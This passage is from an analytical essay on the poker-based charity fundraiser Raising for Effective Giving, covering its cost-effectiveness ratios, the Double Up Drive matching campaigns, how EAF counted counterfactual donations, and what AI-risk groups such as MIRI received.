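The 5 to 1 ratio somewhat understates REG's efficiency, because it includes the cost of running the campaign but not the money the campaign raised. But expenses had more than doubled in a year while ordinary fundraising had not grown. Dickens had written in 2015 that he would probably stop giving to REG at about this ratio unless it raised more for far-future charities, a condition that the PokerStars donation met.

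The ratio for 2016 may overstate REG's efficiency. A participant in the 2015 forum discussion counted four paid staff at REG. If all four had stayed for the whole of 2016 and REG had spent money on nothing else, $80,000 would have paid them $20,000 each. Carl Shulman's objection that some fundraising charities look cheap because their staff work for very little may therefore apply to REG after all. EAF's shared operations team also supported all its projects, and it is unclear whether REG's expenses included a share of that cost.

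EAF also published its own totals, which were larger than REG's and are easy to confuse with them. It said it had collected around $5 million for effective charities in 2017 across the whole foundation. More than $1 million of the donations it handled that year came through regranting, its service for passing tax-deductible donations on to charities abroad. EAF suspected that the tax savings had led to more than $100,000 in additional donations.

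For the first nine months of 2016, EAF reported a total of $586,400 across the foundation, including $409,550 for work on global poverty and $82,450 for AI safety. If that total includes everything REG raised in those months, at least $800,000 of REG's $1.4 million must have come in between October and December. REG's good result in 2016 therefore depended heavily on the end of the year, as did its result in 2017.

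### Why the model did not spread

In its review of 2017, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) concluded that REG's poker model was "difficult to apply to other industries". It listed its delay in reaching this conclusion among its mistakes, because it believed it had had enough data to do so a few months earlier. EAF said its efforts had not succeeded in daily fantasy sports, e-sports, corporate responsibility, or consulting and finance. The list does not include tennis, and there is no sign that REG ever approached tennis players.

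EAF did not publish the data behind its decision. Without knowing how many people REG approached in each field, how many joined and how much they gave, outsiders cannot compare the response in those fields with that of poker players. The result counts against Dickens's prediction of similar rates, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether people in those fields responded weakly or REG made only a half-hearted attempt to recruit them.

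Lack of staff could explain the failures in all these professions, whereas legal trouble could explain only the one in fantasy sports, since New York's decision did not affect consultants or video gamers. Some evidence supports the staffing explanation. Donnelly admitted that REG had put little time into fantasy sports, the search for a Director of Growth continued into 2016, and that year's $80,000 also had to cover the poker work. Money was less scarce in 2017, though EAF does not say how much of it went to other professions.

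The brothers Martin and Tom Crowley, both successful in daily fantasy sports, are a partial test of Alasdair's argument about private fantasy players. They gave $525,000 and $500,000 to a charity drive that the poker player Dan Smith ran at the end of 2016, according to Card Player's *Poker Pro Dan Smith Raises $1.7M In Charity Drive* (2017). They had asked Smith whether an anonymous donation might be more effective. He told them that giving publicly would do more good because it might inspire others to give more, according to PokerGO News' *Smith Scores Seven Figures for Charity*.

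The Crowleys' question fits Alasdair's description of fantasy players as private people. Yet the brothers gave about ten times what five fantasy millionaires would have owed under a 2 percent pledge, and more than REG had raised in all of 2015. The EA Newsletter noted that they also provided matching money for REG's campaign a year later. Privacy did not stop them from giving, though it may have made similar players hard for REG to find. Two donors are too few to show how fantasy players in general would have responded.

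The Crowleys gave through a poker player's fundraising drive, while REG's own efforts in fantasy sports failed. Two poker sites donated, but the wider attempt at corporate responsibility also failed. REG's connections in poker therefore seem to have mattered more than the donor's profession. Its founders were well known in poker and had no comparable standing in finance or e-sports. This is the most plausible explanation for the failures, but it is a guess, and EAF did not give it as its reason.

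Fundraising from poker players also seemed close to its limit. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had found that additional activities in poker no longer increased donations much, roughly as Dickens had feared would happen once REG doubled in size. Most of the money came from a few players at the highest stakes, so EAF decided to concentrate on personal contact and exclusive events for them. It moved other resources into advising wealthy donors and foundations in Germany and Switzerland.

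EAF expected that donors it had already advised would give between $10 million and $20 million in 2018. It left this money out of its fundraising figures because it thought there was a more than 75 percent chance that the donors would have given the vast majority of it without EAF's advice.

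## From 2018 to today: matching campaigns and a new way of counting impact

Most of the money REG raised in 2018 came through the Double Up Drive, a matching campaign led by the poker player Dan Smith. In such a campaign, a few large donors promise to match what other people give to a list of charities, up to a limit. According to The Life You Can Save's *You Donate. They Match. Announcing our new partnership with Double Up Drive!* (2021), the Drive began in 2014, and its organizers choose the charities, collect conditional pledges from the large donors and then open the campaign to the public.

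### How the Drive worked

The Crowley brothers gave more than $1 million to Smith's campaign at the end of 2016, which had 134 donors. Smith put up $175,000 in matching money, according to Card Player. REG supported the next campaign, a $1 million dollar-for-dollar matching challenge that Smith and the Crowleys ran for MIRI and nine other groups (MIRI, 2017). The pool later grew to $2 million. On 27 December, MIRI (2017) reported reaching its matching cap of $300,000, about 12 percent of the $2.5 million it raised in that fundraiser.

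The 2018 Drive opened on 27 November with $1.14 million in matching money. MIRI (2018) names the Drive's sponsors as the poker professionals Smith, Aaron Merchak, Matt Ashton and Stephen Chidwick. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), $940,000 was for eight charities such as GiveDirectly and the Good Food Institute, and $200,000 was for MIRI and REG. An anonymous sponsor added $150,000 in early December. A week later Tom Crowley won a fantasy sports championship and, as he had promised, added half of his winnings, $1.127 million. Donors used up the $2.417 million a day before the Drive was due to end, so Martin Crowley matched everything that came in on the last day.

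REG administered the Drive and could also receive matched donations from it, but those donations did not necessarily pay for fundraising among poker players. In *Our plans for 2019*, Torges and Vollmer (2018) told donors that they could no longer earmark gifts for REG. All donations would by default support all of EAF's work, which by then was mainly research.

Members who take a pledge promise a small share of an unknown income every year. The Drive instead raised a large one-time sum from a handful of rich players and used it to attract donors who had never pledged and might not play poker. Nobody had to work out a player's yearly profit. But REG still depended on luck. One fantasy sports victory supplied about 41 percent of the matching money, and Martin Jacobson's Main Event win had probably supplied most of REG's donations in late 2014.

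Each dollar given in a matching campaign probably brought the chosen charity another dollar it would not otherwise have had, but it is less clear that it brought in extra money for all the charities together. Suppose a shared matching pool of $1 million is certain to run out. Someone who gives $100 to one charity on the list moves $100 of matching money to it from the others, and the matchers still give $1 million in total. Martin Crowley's offer on the last day was different because it covered every donation, so an extra gift could increase the total, provided he would not have given the money anyway.

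### Less staff time for REG

The Drive grew while EAF was losing interest in expanding REG. Torges and Vollmer expected REG to keep raising several million dollars a year but wrote that expansion would not be a priority in 2019. EAF had come to believe that money was best spent on individual scholars, research groups and fairly unknown organizations, and that its earlier fundraising was poorly suited to financing them. It also regretted changing course too slowly.

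The Effective Altruism Foundation (2019) wrote in its review of 2018 that it had put considerably less staff time into REG and had concentrated on its most important existing relationships instead of trying to find many new donors. It had also tested fundraising among blockchain enthusiasts and German philanthropists, spending about 100 hours on each group before giving up on both. REG and regranting together took up the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs.

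This makes the 2018 results harder to interpret. REG had spent money in earlier years to cultivate its donors, and a charity that stops recruiting can look extremely efficient until its existing donors stop giving.

### How EAF counted the 2018 donations

EAF recorded $9,968,506 in donations to other charities through REG and regranting in 2018. It judged that $5,545,762 of this, or 56 percent, would not have been given otherwise. This was more careful than reporting only the money moved, but EAF treated some kinds of donation much more strictly than others. The table shows each kind separately, with some amounts calculated by subtraction from EAF's totals.

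| Source of money | Recorded | Counted as counterfactual | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive: matching money | $2,718,587 | $2,718,587 | 100% |
| Drive: other donors | $2,718,587 | $532,790 | 20% |
| REG outside the Drive | about $2.0 million | $1,908,776 | about 94% |
| Regranting | about $2.5 million | $385,609 | 15.5% |
| Total | $9,968,506 | $5,545,762 | 56% |

EAF scrutinized the other donors to the Drive most closely. The charities had advertised the campaign themselves, so many of these people would probably have given anyway. For everyone who gave $10,000 or more, EAF looked at past donations and asked both the donor and the charity how much the match had mattered. Where it learned nothing, it assumed the match had caused only 10 percent of the gift. The average for these large donors was 15 percent, which EAF also applied to the smaller donors.

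The total that EAF credited implies 20 percent rather than 15. Perhaps 15 percent was an average per donor, and the match had mattered more to some of the largest donors. At a flat 15 percent, EAF would have credited REG with about $125,000 less, which would not have changed REG's ratio much.

Research on matching gives some support to these percentages. The Life You Can Save cites a 2006 study in which announcing a match raised donation amounts by 20 percent and the likelihood of giving by 22 percent. If total giving rises by 20 percent, the match accounts for 20 of every 120 dollars, or 17 percent. If the two effects multiply, the match accounts for 32 percent. EAF's figure is near the lower end of that range.

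EAF counted money that REG raised outside the Drive far more generously. It included everything given through REG's main website, as well as some gifts made directly to REG's recommended charities if the donor confirmed that REG's influence had been essential. EAF staff recognized that some of these donors would have discovered effective altruism without REG, and that REG got no credit for people who followed its recommendations without contacting it. They considered both effects fairly minor because REG had such a dominant role in poker players' giving.

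That argument is reasonable for the typical player but weak for the few people who give the most. Even a donation from Philipp Gruissem, who needed no persuading, would count in full if he made it through the website. Giving What We Can, whose members probably included more people who needed no persuading, had counted only 51 percent of its early members' donations. Counting the same share here would reduce REG's total by almost $900,000.

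Regranting's 15.5 percent comes from a formula. EAF assumed that donations rise by about 1 percent when the cost of giving falls by 1 percent. It concluded that someone who gives *A* dollars with a tax deduction would give *A*√(1 − *m*) without it, where *m* is the donor's marginal tax rate. At the 33 percent rate that EAF used for Germany, a $100 gift would fall to $82, so EAF credits regranting with $18.

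EAF was not confident in this method, which mistakenly uses the total cost of the donation in the formula instead of the price of giving one dollar. With the correct price, the same assumption gives *A*(1 − *m*). The German donor spends $67 either way, which funds a $100 gift with the deduction and a $67 gift without it, so regranting should get credit for the $33 difference. Because of the mistake, the method understates regranting's effect by almost half, but REG's own figures do not change.

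### Would the matchers have given anyway?

Matching money made up more than half of the money credited to REG. EAF counted all of the matching money because the matchers had learned about effective altruism through REG.

The Crowley brothers are the most important test of that claim because they supplied roughly $1.4 million, just over half of the matching money. They came from fantasy sports, where REG's own recruiting had failed, and in 2016 they turned to Smith, not REG, for advice on giving. If REG persuaded Smith and Smith persuaded the Crowleys, both REG and Smith deserve part of the credit. EAF's staff knew these donors and may have had better evidence than they published.

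The reason EAF gave for counting the money would also justify counting it again every year. But someone who first heard of effective altruism from REG in 2014 might have come across it elsewhere by 2018, through friends or the press. The longer ago REG introduced a donor to effective altruism, the less certain it is that this year's donation depends on that introduction.

A separate objection to matching campaigns in general is that the matching funder would typically have donated anyway. *A simple idea for making donation matching counterfactual* raises this objection and suggests that the funder lock cryptocurrency in a smart contract, a program that pays the charity only if someone else matches the money by a deadline and otherwise destroys it. Because the funder cannot donate the locked money after a failed match, donors can be confident that their gifts caused the payment.

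The Double Up Drive gave no such guarantee, and because donors used up the pool in 2018, nobody learned what the matchers would have done with money left over. But this objection applies mainly to the promise made to donors. Even if Smith and the Crowleys would have given their $2.7 million without anyone matching it, REG would still deserve credit if it was the reason they cared about those charities. EAF's figure is wrong only to the extent that the matchers would have supported similar charities without REG.

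### From 32 to 1 to 75 to 1

EAF estimated that REG and regranting together had cost $171,263, and wrote that every dollar spent had raised another $34. Dividing the $5,545,762 credited to them by that cost gives a ratio of about 32 to 1. The ratio for REG alone is much higher, because regranting accounts for most of the cost but little of the credited money. Subtracting regranting's $385,609 leaves about $5.16 million for REG, which is about 75 times the $68,505 in expenses that EAF assigned to it.

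EAF also estimated staff opportunity cost, the money its employees could have donated if they had taken very well-paid jobs instead. It valued each full-time position at $250,000 and assigned $150,000 of the total to REG. Including this cost answers Carl Shulman's objection about low-paid staff and lowers REG's ratio to 24 to 1.

| Assumption about the matching money | Credited to REG | Ratio to expenses | Ratio with opportunity cost |
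|---|---|---|---|
| None would have been given anyway (EAF) | $5.16 million | 75 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| Half would have been given anyway | $3.80 million | 55 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| All would have been given anyway | $2.44 million | 36 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

REG's share of the costs is as uncertain as its share of the credit. EAF stopped keeping separate accounts for each project in 2018, so it estimated the combined expenses from earlier years' figures and from what staff thought they had spent their time on. It then assigned 40 percent to REG and 60 percent to regranting, using a formula based on the number and size of donations. Neither number nor size is a good measure of the work involved, because many of regranting's 5,867 donations were probably routine, whereas a single gift from a poker player might follow months of conversation. The combined expenses also include the failed attempts with blockchain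 enthusiasts and German philanthropists, which belonged to neither project.

If the true split were reversed, with 60 percent for REG, the ratio would be 50 to 1 before opportunity cost and 16 to 1 after it. Even if REG had accounted for all the expenses and opportunity cost of both projects, it would have raised about $9 for every dollar, or $7 if the matchers would have given half their money anyway. The 75 to 1 figure therefore depends heavily on these assumptions, but REG raised several times what it cost in 2018 under all of them.

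Adding earlier costs is another way to correct for the cut in staff time. REG spent a little over $200,000 in 2017, partly on relationships that led to donations a year later. Over the two years, EAF's counterfactual donations total about $9.5 million and REG's expenses total roughly $270,000, a ratio of 35 to 1 before accounting for opportunity cost.

A stricter method would also count the work of people outside EAF as a cost. Smith and the other players put time into the campaign, and the charities promoted it to their supporters, but REG's costs include none of that work. The method would also subtract the good that the money would have done at the charities the donors would otherwise have chosen. EAF knew of more detailed methods and said it might adopt parts of a model that the research group Rethink Priorities had built for RC Forward, a Canadian regranting service.

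### What MIRI and other AI risk groups received

Torges and Vollmer had expected about 15 percent of the money EAF raised in 2018 to go to long-term future causes. For REG, the final share was about 34 percent, or $1.75 million. If each of those dollars did as much good as a dollar given to MIRI, and each of the rest only as much as a dollar spent on bed nets, then on Dickens's AI weights a dollar spent on REG did as much good as nearly $10 given directly to MIRI, even with opportunity cost included. For REG's first year, he had calculated $1.60. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to REG, because not all long-term charities work on AI.

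MIRI reported that its supporters had $229,000 matched during the 2018 Drive. That was almost a quarter of the $951,817 MIRI raised in its year-end fundraiser and about two thirds of its matching money. The Drive was also easier for donors to use than some other matching campaigns. On Giving Tuesday that year, donors exhausted Facebook's $7 million matching pool within 16 seconds, and MIRI's supporters got only $40,072 of it.

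A year later MIRI raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists eight possible reasons, including that MIRI had only one counterfactual matching opportunity, down from three in 2018. The review does not list the Double Up Drive as a source of funds that year. The Drive still supported work on the long-term future. Gertler's *EA Organization Updates* (2020) reports that the Drive's total for 2019 was $3,421,524. Of this, $640,000 went to the Forethought Foundation, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety among other things. The Drive also helped animal charities, matching more than $234,000 for a fund run by Animal Charity Evaluators (2020).

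MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists REG with a total of $204,167. That probably understates REG's role considerably, because MIRI adds matching funds to the totals of the active supporters who attracted them. The 2017 challenge and the 2018 Drive alone brought MIRI about $529,000 in matching funds. Even so, $529,000 is much less than the $15.9 million MIRI has received from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

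### REG and the Drive after 2019

REG promised to publish an analysis of the 2019 Drive's counterfactual impact later in 2020, according to Gertler. If EAF had credited REG with the same 60 percent as in 2018, REG's share would have been about $2 million.

By then, EAF was shifting its main focus to research on how conflicts involving advanced AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale. It moved from Berlin to London and in 2020 renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk. It planned to keep REG going without expanding it, because raising money for other charities did not directly serve its new focus and REG was difficult to enlarge.

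The Drive meanwhile became a separate charity, which Charity Navigator's *Double Up Drive Inc* lists in Las Vegas. By late 2021 it had helped raise more than $18 million, and The Life You Can Save had become a partner. The Drive also moved away from AI risk. *Double your donation with matching opportunities* (Grimes, 2022) lists its ten charities for 2022, which include the Against Malaria Foundation, StrongMinds and the Clean Air Task Force, but no group that works mainly on AI.

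The Drive has continued on a smaller scale. Double Up Drive reports a total of $1,153,848 for ten charities in 2025, about a fifth of the 2018 total, and $29,887,133 since 2014. That leaves at most $11.9 million for the five years from 2021 to 2025, or about $2.4 million a year. On its website, the Drive still invites people to contribute to the matching pool for its next campaign.

There is much less evidence of activity at REG. It still had a team page in 2022, which the EA Forum cites. By April 2026, MIRI listed REG among its past contributors, a category for donors who have given it less than $500 in the previous five years. REG could still be raising money for other charities, and it is unclear whether any players still give under the pledge.
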